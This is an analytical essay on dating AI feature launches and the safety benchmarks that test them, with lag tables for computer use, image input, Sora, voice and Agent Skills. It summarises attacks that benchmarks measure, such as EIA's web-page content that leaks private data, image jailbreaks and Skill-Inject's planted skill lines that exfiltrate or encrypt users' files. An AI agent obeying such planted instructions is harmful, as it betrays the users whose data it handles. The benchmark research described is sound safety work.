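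Claims to be first aren't reliable either. Tur and colleagues call SafeArena the first benchmark to focus on the deliberate misuse of web agents, but BrowserART had been testing deliberate misuse of browser agents since October 2024, and SafeArena doesn't cite it. The two differ in some ways, with SafeArena having 250 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless version, and BrowserART having 100. But an analyst who accepted the claim would date the first such benchmark to the wrong year.

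An analyst dating a benchmark should trust its arXiv version history over any citation. When only the paper's arXiv number is available, it gives the month of the announcement but not the day, so the analyst should report the lag as a range about 30 days wide.

### When the paper comes before the data

A paper can describe a benchmark before anyone else can run it. In the first version of the CUAHarm paper, Tian and colleagues wrote that they "will publicly release" the benchmark, and gave an address on the code-sharing site GitHub. When that version appeared, readers could learn that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 59% of the malicious computer tasks, but they couldn't be sure the tasks were available yet.

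The paper gives no date for the release. Outsiders could first have run CUAHarm on 31 July 2025 at the earliest, but the actual date is unknown and could be later. Time and cost would not have stopped many testers, since running one model through the whole set took about ten minutes and usually cost $1 to $4. But testers needed the files, which include the task descriptions, the settings for a sandboxed computer and the scripts that check whether the agent succeeded.

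To narrow the range, an analyst can search the repository's history for the first change that added working tasks and scripts. A repository that contains only a title and a promise to release the code later shouldn't count. An archived copy of the page also helps, because it proves that the public could see the files by the date it was archived.

The first version's date doesn't apply to everything in later versions, either. Tian and colleagues originally tested six models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the newest. Their GPT-5 results must come from a later version, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The 31 July date is therefore right for the benchmark's tasks but too early for its GPT-5 results.

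BrowserART had a much shorter gap, if any, between paper and data. According to ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source software, the benchmark's GitHub repository was created on 11 October 2024, though it may not have been public that day. The second version of the paper links to both code and data, so they were probably available by 21 October. That leaves a possible error of ten days, which is small compared with CUAHarm's open-ended range.

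Before releasing anything to the public, Kumar and colleagues gave their BrowserART findings and data to the companies whose models they had tested. This sensibly gave the companies some warning, but it also means that a developer can have had the test before its public date.

Other benchmark builders may never release their data, for fear of helping people who want to cause harm. Kumar and colleagues considered this risk and decided to publish, partly because any determined team could get similar results on its own. If a team withheld its data, its paper would have a preprint date but no data release date, and it wouldn't count as a dedicated safety benchmark, however early it appeared.

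Peer review is of limited help in dating a benchmark. Acceptance shows that reviewers found the work good enough for a conference, but they don't necessarily run the benchmark, and the publication date depends largely on the conference's calendar. Two benchmarks finished in the same week could be published months apart because they went to different conferences. The results in a formal-looking paper may also be unsettled. Tur and colleagues state in their abstract that GPT-4o completed 34.7% of SafeArena's harmful requests, but their conclusion gives 22.8%.

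### The first use by someone else

A result in a shared test suite, a system card or a leaderboard can set the adoption date, but each provides different evidence.

A shared suite runs many benchmarks on common software. When its maintainers add a benchmark, they have at least got the code to work outside the original laboratory. But they may not have published results for any particular product, so an analyst has to check whether results came with the code or later.

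A leaderboard publishes results, usually for several models at once, but outsiders may not be able to repeat them. Kumar and colleagues, for example, describe Scale AI's leaderboard for resistance to attacks as private, in contrast to the public benchmarks they list beside it. Many leaderboards also belong to the team that built the benchmark, and those don't count as adoption. A leaderboard's page may show only the date of its latest update, so archived copies are the best source for dates.

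Use by developers is the most directly relevant to products, but it is hard to date. OpenAI's card for Operator reports a result on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of how well models resist attempts to get around their safety training. Operator scored 0.66, against 0.37 for GPT-4o, where higher is safer. StrongREJECT's arXiv number is from February 2024, about 11 months before the card. OpenAI or another developer may have used the benchmark earlier, so 11 months is an upper limit on the adoption delay.

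OSWorld, the benchmark of everyday computer tasks, shows why an analyst has to keep looking for earlier uses. Its arXiv number is from April 2024. The Operator card reports a score of 38.1% in a section that OpenAI added on 11 March 2025, 11 months later. But Anthropic had already published an OSWorld score when it launched computer use in October 2024, so the delay was six months at most. The Operator card is also dated 23 January at the top, and an analyst who used that date for the OSWorld result would put it 47 days too early.

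StrongREJECT was made for chat and OSWorld measures skill, so neither is a safety benchmark for agents. A search found no reliable date for the first system card to report a result on an agent safety benchmark, so these two delays can only suggest how long adoption might take. Developers may well adopt skill benchmarks faster, since a high score helps sell the product.

BrowserART had been public for 104 days when OpenAI launched Operator, a browser agent. Its creators had tested OpenAI's models and shared the data with the companies beforehand. OpenAI also lists Scale AI among the organizations that helped attack Operator before release. Yet the card contains no BrowserART result. OpenAI may have run the benchmark and left it out, or may have preferred its own tests, which it could tailor to Operator's rules about confirmations and forbidden purchases. Either way, the card doesn't provide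 an adoption date.

Outsiders do most of the reporting after a release, so system cards aren't the only place to look. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined evaluations of matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, comparing 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model with 248 sources that appeared afterwards. Independent evaluators produced 211 of the later sources. Developers produced the other 37, or about 15%, and 20 of those also covered other companies' models.

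The independent evaluations were also more detailed, averaging 2.64 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports. Part of this gap may arise because Reuel and colleagues accepted outsiders' papers only if they had passed peer review, but accepted developers' blog posts and press releases. They also studied models in general, not agents or product features, and didn't count the days between release and evaluation. Still, an analyst who looks for adoption only in system cards will probably miss a lot of it and date the rest too late.

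### Why many benchmarks have no adoption date

Some benchmarks may never get an adoption date. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and put only 7 of them in the top tier, "Popular".

Solanke includes a benchmark in this tier if it is a recognized standard in the field or has a great many citations, so the tier may include benchmarks that appear in no system card and omit some that appear in several. The figure suggests that few benchmarks become common reference points, but it doesn't show how many have been adopted at least once, which is all that an adoption date requires.

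Poor maintenance is a more direct obstacle. Solanke counts 137 benchmarks with stale GitHub repositories and 96 with stale datasets on Hugging Face. This may not matter much for a list of harmful questions, since the questions still work. But an agent benchmark depends on software that operates a browser or desktop, and someone has to update that software after changes such as Anthropic's replacement of its computer use tool.

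Solanke also reports that 36% of the benchmarks circulate only as arXiv preprints. The catalogue's summary lists 46 preprints, which is 24% of 195, so the 36% figure probably excludes benchmarks whose place of publication is unknown. A lack of peer review doesn't prevent adoption. AdvBench, a benchmark associated with a 2023 paper on attacking language models, is still a preprint but has more than 2,600 citations.

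Adoption dates depend at least as much on developers' habits as on the benchmarks' condition. Companies that keep their safety results private could have run public benchmarks without leaving an adoption date. One employee of a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." A benchmark that mainly produces embarrassing results is unlikely to meet the first two conditions.

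Finally, very new benchmarks are censored cases, like features still in beta. One posted in November 2026 has had little time to appear in anyone's system card by early December.

Leaving out benchmarks that no one has adopted yet would distort the results. Suppose an analyst averages the adoption delay over benchmarks adopted by December 2026. A benchmark from June 2026 can only be in the sample if it was adopted within about six months, whereas one from 2024 could have taken two years. The newer benchmarks will seem to have been adopted faster even if the speed of adoption hasn't changed. To avoid this, the analyst has to keep the unadopted benchmarks in the data and record how long each has been waiting.

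### Preprint date or adoption date

The preprint date is the easier one to defend as a general rule. arXiv records it in the same way for every paper, and neither a product's developer nor a conference committee can move it afterwards. Outsiders can also learn something from a benchmark before anyone adopts it. Kumar and colleagues published results for agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the BrowserART paper itself, so the public could see that refusals in chat didn't carry over to the browser as soon as the paper came out. (They ran the models in an open-source agent program, so these weren't tests of a finished product like Operator.)

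The most serious objection is that a preprint can get credit for a test that nobody can run. CUAHarm's first version is an example, and if people started judging the field by its lag, researchers would have a reason to post papers early and finish the benchmark later. Requiring the data to be available solves most of this problem. B then becomes the later of the paper's submission date and the date outsiders could first download a working test. This changes BrowserART's date by ten days at most, but CUAHarm's remains undetermined until someone establishes when the files appeared.

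That rule still counts a benchmark that works but that nobody ever uses. This is a weakness if the purpose is to find out whether a product's users were any safer. The adoption date works better because, by then, someone with no stake in the benchmark's success has got it running and thought the results worth reporting.

But the adoption date often depends on the developers whose products are being tested. A developer can delay it by running a benchmark privately and not publishing the results, or bring it forward by choosing an easy benchmark for its next system card. Since the developer also controls the launch date, the lag could mostly reflect when it chooses to publicize its work. Using the date when outsiders adopt the benchmark partly avoids this problem, although they may have to wait for access to the product.

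These objections don't seem equally serious. An analyst can check whether a benchmark's files are available and correct the date if they aren't, but can't make a similar correction for results that a company never published. The preprint date, adjusted for the data's release, is therefore the better main choice for measuring how quickly researchers respond to a new feature. The adoption date suits a regulator who wants to know whether companies use the tests that researchers build, provided that the regulator also reports how many benchmarks have no adoption date yet.

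## Deciding which benchmark belongs to which feature

An analyst who has chosen how to date launches and benchmarks still needs a rule for matching benchmarks to features. For Claude's computer use, six plausible benchmarks give lags from −13 to 599 days, counting from the public beta of 22 October 2024 to each benchmark's first arXiv version.

The six benchmarks differ in what the agent controls and in how the harm arises. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gives agents malicious requests, such as ordering a fake passport, and simulated tools such as web search and email. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) consists of ordinary office tasks in a browser, each with rules the agent must not break. *SafeArena* also uses websites, but its harmful tasks are deliberate misuse. *RiOSWorld* tests agents on a desktop, where the risk comes from the user's request in some tasks and from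 the environment in others.

OS-BLIND gives desktop agents only harmless instructions. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) keeps the instructions from 40 tasks in OSWorld, the benchmark of everyday computer skills, but changes the environment so that an agent can finish each task either safely or while breaking a safety constraint.

| Benchmark | First arXiv date | Size | What it tests | Lag from the computer use beta |
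|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 11 October 2024 | 110 malicious tasks, 440 with variants | Whether an agent with simulated tools carries out harmful requests | −11 days |
| *ST-WebAgentBench* | 9 October 2024 | 222 tasks, later 375 | Whether a web agent follows safety rules during office work | −13 days |
| SafeArena | 6 March 2025 | 250 harmful tasks, 250 safe ones | Whether a web agent helps a malicious user | 135 days |
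| RiOSWorld | Mid-2025 | 492 risky tasks | Whether a desktop agent attempts and completes risky actions | Seven to eight months |
| OS-BLIND | 2026, probably after 24 March | 300 tasks | Whether harmless instructions still lead a desktop agent to cause harm | Probably over 518 days |
| OSGuard | 13 June 2026 | 324 single actions, 45 full tasks | Whether agents, and the filters that check them, respect safety constraints | 599 days |

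OS-BLIND's date is inferred from its reference list, which cites a web page accessed on 24 March 2026. AgentHarm's date is much firmer. Andriushchenko and colleagues submitted it to arXiv on a Friday, 21 minutes before the deadline, so it could have become public that Sunday, nine days before the beta.

### How narrowly to define the feature

AgentHarm has a lag of −11 days, so it predates Claude's ability to operate a desktop, but its agents never see a screen. They call short programs that imitate a search engine or a mailbox and return prepared results. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because it is safe and easy to run, and they acknowledge that it makes the tasks easier and less realistic. AgentHarm therefore can't show whether an agent would obey an instruction in a screenshot or click through a warning.

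The launch date also depends on how broadly the feature is defined. Tool use in general launched well before October 2024, since ChatGPT was already offering web search and a code interpreter to millions of people when AgentHarm came out. An analyst who broadens the feature to match AgentHarm should therefore move F earlier too, which makes AgentHarm late instead of early. Pairing a broad benchmark with the launch of a narrow feature will usually make the benchmark look earlier than it was.

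Choosing between a browser benchmark and a desktop benchmark is harder. Operator worked only in a browser, so SafeArena is a fair match, with a lag of 42 days from Operator's launch. Claude's computer use can operate a whole desktop, including files and system settings that a website-based test doesn't cover. An analyst who requires a desktop benchmark has to wait for *OS-Harm*, which has 150 tasks and runs in the OSWorld environment. Its arXiv number gives only the month, June 2025, so the lag from the launch of Claude's computer use is between 222 and 251 days.

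Requiring a computer-use benchmark to test the desktop may be too strict, because people do much of their work in a browser, and a browser test would catch many of the harms they are likely to encounter. A reasonable compromise is to call a browser benchmark a partial match for computer use and report its lag separately.

### Which harm the benchmark must cover

Benchmarks for agents cover roughly three kinds of harm, which a coder (someone who classifies items by a written rule) can tell apart by who wants the harm. In misuse, the user wants it. With hostile content, a third party wants it and plants a false instruction or a scam where the agent will find it. In an accident, nobody wants it, but the agent deletes the wrong files or weakens a security setting while doing what it was told.

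Andriushchenko and colleagues make much the same distinctions when they contrast AgentHarm with earlier work. They describe AgentDojo as a test of planted instructions and ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools, as a test of accidents.

Accidents can be easy to miss because the agent appears to succeed. An agent with no filter finished all 45 of OSGuard's full tasks but broke a safety constraint in 17 of them (37.8%). The best filter that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tried lowered this to 15 (33.3%).

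A model can also look safe on one benchmark and unsafe on another made for the same feature. OS-BLIND tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on its own benchmark and on OS-Harm, and the model caused harm in 73% of the OS-BLIND tasks and 9% of the OS-Harm tasks. The researchers had an interest in showing that their benchmark was harder, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by that alone. An analyst who matched the feature to OS-Harm would date the arrival of testing to June 2025, when the failures that OS-BLIND found were still mostly unmeasured.

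The choice of harm can therefore change the lag by a year. An analyst who accepts tests for any harm can date desktop testing to June 2025 or earlier, but one who wants a benchmark devoted to harmless instructions, and considers only these six, would use OS-BLIND, from 2026.

### When an attack counts as a benchmark

Security researchers often publish a single attack together with the cases they tried it on. The EIA attack, which became public in September 2024, plants content in web pages to make an agent leak its user's private information. OS-BLIND lists EIA among earlier benchmarks, with 177 risky tasks in one category.

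If EIA counts, testing of web agents against hostile content began 22 to 51 days before the computer use beta. An analyst who rejects EIA and uses WASP, an April 2025 benchmark of planted instructions, gets a lag of 161 to 190 days.

The main reason to leave such papers out is that they test one trick. A developer can block that trick and get an excellent score while similar attacks still work. The result may also depend on a quirk of the setup. OS-BLIND criticizes some tests with malicious pop-ups for using windows that don't close, so an agent that recognizes the trick and clicks the close button still fails. It also criticizes parts of RiOSWorld for this, though, so a large benchmark can have the same flaw.

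An attack paper with public files lets anyone check whether a new product is vulnerable, which is the main purpose of a benchmark. It seems better to judge these papers by whether others can reuse them than by how many attacks they contain. If a paper's tasks and scoring are public and work on an agent that the paper didn't test, it counts as a benchmark, with a note that it covers a single attack. A video of one product being fooled doesn't count because it doesn't give others a test to reuse.

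The same approach works for safety tests inside larger benchmarks. *macOSWorld* mainly measures skill, with 202 tasks on macOS, but it includes a separate set for deception attacks that a coder going by the title would miss.

### The first benchmark, the third or full coverage

If several benchmarks pass all these tests, the analyst has to decide which one marks the end of the lag. Using the first is simple and suits a study of how fast researchers respond. But the date can then depend on a single thin or eccentric paper, and the first benchmark tends to appear sooner when more groups work on the subject.

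Waiting for the third benchmark makes the result less dependent on any single paper, but the number three is arbitrary, and one excellent benchmark may be worth more than three poor ones. The result also still depends on the earlier decisions about which benchmarks to include. If the list contains BrowserART, ST-WebAgentBench and SafeArena, the third to appear is SafeArena, at 135 days. If EIA is added, the third benchmark appears earlier, in October 2024.

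A third option is to wait until benchmarks cover every harm on a list. One benchmark can do this alone. *OS-Harm* covers misuse, planted instructions and misbehavior by the model itself, though 150 tasks spread over three harms leaves only about 50 for each. Several benchmarks can also do it between them. Let S(h) be the set of benchmarks that cover harm h, and let B(b) be the date of benchmark b. The lag to full coverage is then

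L = max over h of [ min over b in S(h) of B(b) ] − F

The analyst finds the date of the earliest benchmark for each harm, takes the latest of those dates and subtracts the launch date. The resulting lag can't be longer than the lag to the first benchmark that covers every harm.

For computer use, the lag depends heavily on whether browser benchmarks count. If they do, BrowserART covers misuse, EIA covers hostile content and ST-WebAgentBench covers accidents, and all three appeared before the beta opened. BrowserART appeared last, so the lag to full coverage is −11 days. If only desktop benchmarks count, the lag is seven or eight months.

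Full coverage is the closest of these to what a worried user would want to know, but it requires a fixed list of harms. If researchers discover a fourth kind of harm in 2027 and the analyst adds it, the lag for a feature from 2024 becomes three years. It is safest to report the first benchmark for each harm separately, so that readers can see which one was late.

### Authors disagree about earlier work

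Benchmark papers are an unreliable source for these classifications, although most compare their work with earlier benchmarks and using those comparisons would save time. For example, OS-BLIND argues that existing evaluations mostly target misuse and planted instructions, and overlook cases where the user's request is entirely harmless. Yet its own table marks 11 of 17 earlier benchmarks as using only harmless instructions.

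They can explain most of this. In many of the 11, the harm comes from instructions that an attacker has planted for the agent, whereas OS-BLIND also includes scams aimed at the user, such as phishing emails. Others test for risky habits in the agent and don't require a concrete harmful result. These differences are real, but whether they amount to a gap depends on how finely the coder divides the subject. A coder who sorts harms into three broad kinds would find that earlier benchmarks had covered most of what OS-BLIND covers.

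The table also simplifies by giving RiOSWorld a cross for harmless instructions because some of its tasks are malicious requests. A coder working from the table might therefore file RiOSWorld under misuse. In its text, OS-BLIND places parts of RiOSWorld under misuse, planted instructions and accidents. RiOSWorld itself divides its risks into those that come from the user and those that come from the environment, which fits OS-BLIND's text better than the table.

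The choice of rows and columns also matters. The table leaves out BrowserART and ST-WebAgentBench, both from October 2024. Its six columns of ticks and crosses cover features such as tasks that span several applications, and only OS-BLIND has a tick in all six.

Researchers have to show reviewers that their work is new, so even honest ones have a reason to describe earlier work narrowly and to choose comparisons that highlight what they added. ST-WebAgentBench's abstract describes existing benchmarks as measuring only whether an agent finishes its task. RiOSWorld describes earlier research as either lacking realistic environments or covering only a few types of risk.

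Authors sometimes correct themselves. Tur and colleagues claimed to be first in their March 2025 preprint, but their conference abstract calls SafeArena simply "a benchmark". A coder should treat such claims as leads to check, and classify each benchmark by its tasks.

### How one survey drew the boundary

Yu and colleagues had to solve a similar problem before reviewing 210 safety benchmarks. They counted any benchmark designed to reduce harm from AI, whether immediate or long-term, physical or social. This definition includes work that its authors describe as ethics, fairness, privacy or trustworthiness and never call "safety". ST-WebAgentBench would easily qualify, though someone with a narrower idea of safety might see it as a test of whether agents follow company policy.

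To find candidates, they searched arXiv and the papers of major conferences for titles and abstracts that contained the word "benchmark" and at least one term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They then read the abstracts and kept papers in English that introduced a safety benchmark. This search would miss an attack paper that never uses the word "benchmark", so the method partly settles the question about single attacks in advance.

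The researchers stopped coding when new benchmarks no longer showed new patterns. This seemed to happen after 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to be sure. That is sensible for a study of benchmark design, but a study of the lag can't stop this way because it depends on the earliest match, which might be in a paper that nobody coded.

The survey also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) "explicitly specify the risks they uncover". The wording is ambiguous, but the surrounding discussion is about stating which risks a benchmark leaves out, so "uncover" probably means "fail to cover". On either reading, coders can't expect a clear statement of scope for about two-thirds of the benchmarks and will have to open the task files to decide which feature each one belongs to.

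### A rule that two coders can apply

The following rule uses only things that a coder can check in a launch announcement or in a benchmark's files:

1. Write one sentence, based on the developer's announcement, about what the model controls and how. Use it to set both the launch date and the match.
2. Keep a benchmark only if outsiders can download its tasks and scoring and run them on an agent that the authors didn't test.
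3. Keep it only if the agent works through the same controls as the feature. If the tasks reach only part of what the feature can reach, mark it as a partial match.
4. Read the tasks and ask who wants the harm in each one. Credit the benchmark with misuse, hostile content or accidents if at least 20 tasks are of that kind.
5. For each kind of harm, take the earliest full match, and report the earliest partial match next to it.

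The threshold of 20 is arbitrary, but it is low enough to include OSGuard's 45 full tasks and high enough to exclude a handful of examples in a much larger set. Setting it before looking at any dates matters most.

Under this rule, step 3 excludes AgentHarm for computer use. ST-WebAgentBench and SafeArena are partial matches for computer use but full matches for Operator. RiOSWorld probably qualifies for all three kinds of harm, which gives a lag of seven or eight months. OSGuard's 45 tasks count toward accidents, but its 324 single actions don't, because in those a filter judges one proposed step and no agent carries out a task.

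Careful coders will still disagree about some cases. In one kind of OS-BLIND task, the agent follows an instruction that OS-BLIND classes as harmless and forwards an abusive message. One coder might call this misuse, because somebody presumably wants the message sent, and another might call it an accident.

For such cases, Yu and colleagues had two people code 10 items and discuss their differences, and the team then revised the rules. They divided up the benchmarks, and a second author checked each person's work. This improves consistency, but a checker who sees the first answer may be inclined to accept it. For the lag, it would be better if two people coded every candidate without seeing each other's answers and the analyst published both sets before any discussion.

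A common way to summarize their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of candidates on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders judge 40 candidates. Both accept 8, both reject 26, the first alone accepts 2 and the second alone accepts 4. They agree on 34 of the 40, so p_o is 0.85. The first accepts 25% of the candidates and the second 30%, so p_e is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.60, and κ is about 0.63.

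Kappa counts every disagreement between coders equally, but only some disagreements change the lag. If the coders disagree about a benchmark from 2026 when both have accepted one from 2025 for the same harm, the lag stays the same. If they disagree about the earliest candidate, the lag may change by eight months. The analyst should therefore also calculate the lag separately from each coder's matches and, where the results differ, publish both and name the benchmark that caused the difference.

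## The lag computed under each pair of dates

The lag depends on which benchmark the analyst matches to the launch and which date the analyst uses for each. For computer use, choices that all look reasonable give lags from −677 to 599 days.

### Computer use

The table pairs four launches with four benchmarks. Benchmarks have their preprint dates, and each cell gives the lag in days.

| Benchmark | Claude beta, 22 October 2024 | Operator preview, 23 January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Claude general availability, 19 August 2026 |
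|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART, 11 October 2024 | −11 | −104 | −279 | −677 |
| RiOSWorld, 31 May 2025 | 221 | 128 | −47 | −445 |
| CUAHarm, 31 July 2025 | 282 | 189 | 14 | −384 |
| OSGuard, 13 June 2026 | 599 | 506 | 331 | −67 |

The exact date for RiOSWorld comes from the entry for the BrowserART paper by Kumar and colleagues in a catalogue of agent papers kept by Ohio State University's language-processing group. With that date, RiOSWorld's lag behind the Claude beta, earlier estimated at seven to eight months, is 221 days.

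The lag in the cell for CUAHarm and the Claude beta is 282 days, counted from the beta on 22 October 2024 to the preprint on 31 July 2025. This is the sum of the 9 days left in October and the 273 days from November through July (30 + 31 + 31 + 28 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31).

The rest of the row can be calculated by subtraction. Operator launched 93 days after the Claude beta, so CUAHarm's lag from Operator is 282 − 93 = 189 days. ChatGPT agent launched 175 days after Operator, so the lag from it is 189 − 175 = 14 days. Claude's general availability came another 398 days later, which gives a lag of 14 − 398 = −384 days. The same three subtractions work for every other row, because moving the launch date a day later always shortens the lag by a day.

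### How much of the spread comes from the launch date

This regularity makes it possible to say exactly how much each choice contributes. For any set of launch dates F and benchmark dates B, the distance between the longest and the shortest lag is

(latest B − earliest B) + (latest F − earliest F)

For the desktop benchmarks CUAHarm and OSGuard, the lag ranges from −384 to 599 days, a spread of 983 days. About two-thirds of that spread comes from the choice of launch date, since Claude's general availability came 666 days after its beta. The other 317 days come from the choice of benchmark.

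That result is fragile because it depends on a single column, Claude's general availability date. Without it, the launch dates span only 268 days, and the choice of benchmark matters more. Adding benchmarks also weakens the result. RiOSWorld widens the benchmark range from 317 to 378 days, and BrowserART widens it to 610, nearly as wide as the range of launch dates. Which choice matters more therefore depends partly on which dates are included.

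### Small details that change the sign

Four cells are close enough to zero, or depend enough on a particular record, that a minor decision reverses them.

BrowserART came before the Claude beta by both its submission date and its announcement date. An analyst who waits for peer review, however, would use the conference version, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, and date it to the conference's opening in April 2025. The row then becomes 184, 91, −84 and −482, so the lag changes sign for both the Claude beta and Operator.

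CUAHarm's lag of 14 days from ChatGPT agent depends just as much on the choice of date. It is counted from 17 July 2025, when OpenAI began the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), Pro subscribers would have access by the end of that day, and Plus and Team subscribers over the next few days. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025) reproduces a 24 July post in which OpenAI announced that it had finished this rollout. Counting from that day gives a lag of 7 days. According to OpenAI's release notes, Enterprise and Edu customers got access on 8 August. For them the lag is −8 days, because CUAHarm came out before they had the product. All of these figures are minimums, since the CUAHarm files may have appeared later than the paper.

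OSGuard came out 67 days before Claude's computer use left beta. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan have since revised the paper, and its third version is dated 9 October 2026. An analyst who used the latest version's date, as many reference lists do, would get a lag of 51 days and conclude that Anthropic finished the feature first.

Some of the sixteen pairs also make more sense than others. Operator worked only in a browser, so BrowserART is a good match for it and the desktop benchmarks are poor ones. ChatGPT agent had a browser and also a virtual computer with a terminal for running commands. CUAHarm, whose tasks an agent can attempt through a terminal, therefore suits ChatGPT agent much better than it suits Operator.

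In its launch post for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says users can ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web for the first time. This wording could mislead an analyst, because Operator had been taking such actions since January. The statement is true only because Operator had its own website.

### Image input in GPT-4

Computer use could be unusual, because few features stay in beta for 666 days. The same comparison works for older features with shorter release histories.

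OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). The model could take images as well as text, but OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, describes image input as a research preview that was not publicly available and mentions a single partner. That partner was Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision. In March 2023 it began work on an assistant that describes pictures, according to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023).

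Plus and Enterprise subscribers had to wait until 25 September 2023, when OpenAI began to give them image input. OpenAI expected the rollout to take two weeks, according to its *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). Developers got a finished version on 9 April 2024, when a new GPT-4 Turbo model with image input became generally available in the API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4 model for ChatGPT and via API* (2024).

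The benchmark is *MM-SafetyBench*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that a picture related to a harmful question could get a model to answer it, even when the underlying language model had safety training. They tested 12 models on 5,040 text-image pairs covering 13 kinds of harmful request. The preprint is dated 30 November 2023, and an error of a day would not change the sign of any lag below.

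| Launch event for image input | Date | Lag of MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, one partner only | 14 March 2023 | 261 days |
| Rollout to paying subscribers begins | 25 September 2023 | 66 days |
| Planned end of the rollout | 9 October 2023 | 52 days |
| General availability in the API | 9 April 2024 | −131 days |

Outside researchers couldn't send the model an image until 195 of the 261 days counted from the announcement had passed. It seems unfair to blame researchers for those 195 days, though Liu and colleagues focused mainly on open-source models and didn't need OpenAI's permission to start. Counting from general availability in April 2024 gives a lag of −131 days, which hides the more than six months in which subscribers had already been sending pictures to ChatGPT. The September date is the best single choice and gives a lag of about two months.

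This benchmark can be harder to find than to date. Liu and colleagues still ask readers on their project page to cite the paper as *Query-Relevant Images Jailbreak Large Multi-Modal Models*. That title sounds like it describes a single attack, and a coder who searched titles for the word "benchmark" would miss the paper.

### Video generation in Sora

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, has the simplest history of the five features compared here. OpenAI showed it on 15 February 2024, when only selected testers and artists could use it, and released it to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December 2024. *T2VSafetyBench* (2024), by Miao, Zhu and colleagues, has an arXiv number from July 2024, between those two dates. It is a set of prompts for testing whether a generator will make harmful video.

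The paper's number gives only the month, July, so each lag is a range. The lag is 137 to 167 days when measured from the demonstration. It is −161 to −131 days when measured from the release, because the benchmark came out first.

The second lag is negative because 298 days passed between the demonstration and the release. Researchers learned from the demonstration what kind of product was coming and had time to write prompts for it, but they couldn't run those prompts on Sora itself until December. The negative lag here means that a test was ready when the product was released, which is useful, but nobody outside OpenAI's circle of testers yet knew how Sora would do on it.

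### Speech in GPT-4o

OpenAI demonstrated spoken conversation with GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It opened the feature to a small group of Plus subscribers on 30 July and began giving it to all Plus and Team subscribers on 24 September.

A suitable benchmark is harder to find, and the closest one with a date is *SafeBench*. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed it for models that handle several kinds of input and report that it extends to audio. They tested 18 open-source and 6 commercial models, including GPT-4o. PromptLayer, a software company, dates the paper to 24 October 2024 in its summary, *Is Your AI Safe?* (2024). The lag is then 164 days from the demonstration, 86 from the release to the first subscribers and 30 from the wider release.

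SafeBench is only a partial match because it mainly tests other inputs and includes audio as an extension. An analyst could reasonably require a benchmark designed for speech from the start, with tasks such as imitating a real person's voice. All three lags would then grow, unless such a benchmark appeared before 24 October 2024.

The launch date is also open to dispute because OpenAI had already added voice conversations to ChatGPT on 25 September 2023, in the same release as image input. That earlier version used one model to turn the user's speech into text and another to read ChatGPT's answer aloud. If the feature is defined as being able to talk to ChatGPT, it launched on that date and SafeBench came 395 days later.

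Both definitions are reasonable, and the better starting point depends on the harm. For harms that depend on the model hearing the user's voice, it is 2024. The language model in the 2023 version only received a transcript, so a text benchmark could cover much of that version. For fraud and the impersonation of public figures, 2023 is the better date, because that version already produced a lifelike synthetic voice and OpenAI warned at the time that the technology behind it could help criminals do both.

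### Agent Skills

These three features are now historical, so it is worth adding one from the current generation of products. Anthropic launched Agent Skills as a beta on 16 October 2025. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent to do a particular job. The first release came with skills for PowerPoint, Excel, Word and PDF files, and let customers upload their own. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions only when a task seems to need them. Agent Skills left beta on 19 August 2026, the same day as computer use and 307 days after launch. (The date in the beta's name is two weeks too early.)

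Strangers write many of these skills, which creates a new danger. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compares this to installing software that might contain malware. In one example, a skill for making presentations includes a line, deep in its design advice, that tells the agent to back up every file to the attacker's server. In another, a guide to writing Python code includes an "encryption procedure" that locks the user's documents, sends away the passwords and deletes the originals.

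Their benchmark has 202 pairs of a planted instruction and an ordinary task, across 23 skills. Some are instructions an agent should never follow. Others, such as the backup line, are harmful only in some settings, so Schmotz and colleagues test them under different company policies. The agent should comply if the policy approves backups to that server, but complying counts as a security failure if the policy forbids them. The attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on leading models.

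The date printed on the paper, 26 February 2026, gives a lag of 133 days from the beta and −174 days from general availability. A printed date can belong to a later version, but the arXiv number is also from February, so the true lag from the beta is between 108 and 135 days.

Other choices of benchmark are possible:

| Candidate for Agent Skills | Date | Lag from the beta | Lag from general availability |
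|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | June 2024 | −502 to −473 days | −809 to −780 days |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 15 January 2026 | 91 days | −216 days |
| Skill-Inject | 26 February 2026 | 133 days | −174 days |
| *SkillSafetyBench* | May 2026 | 197 to 227 days | −110 to −80 days |
| *MalSkillBench* | June 2026 | 228 to 257 days | −79 to −50 days |

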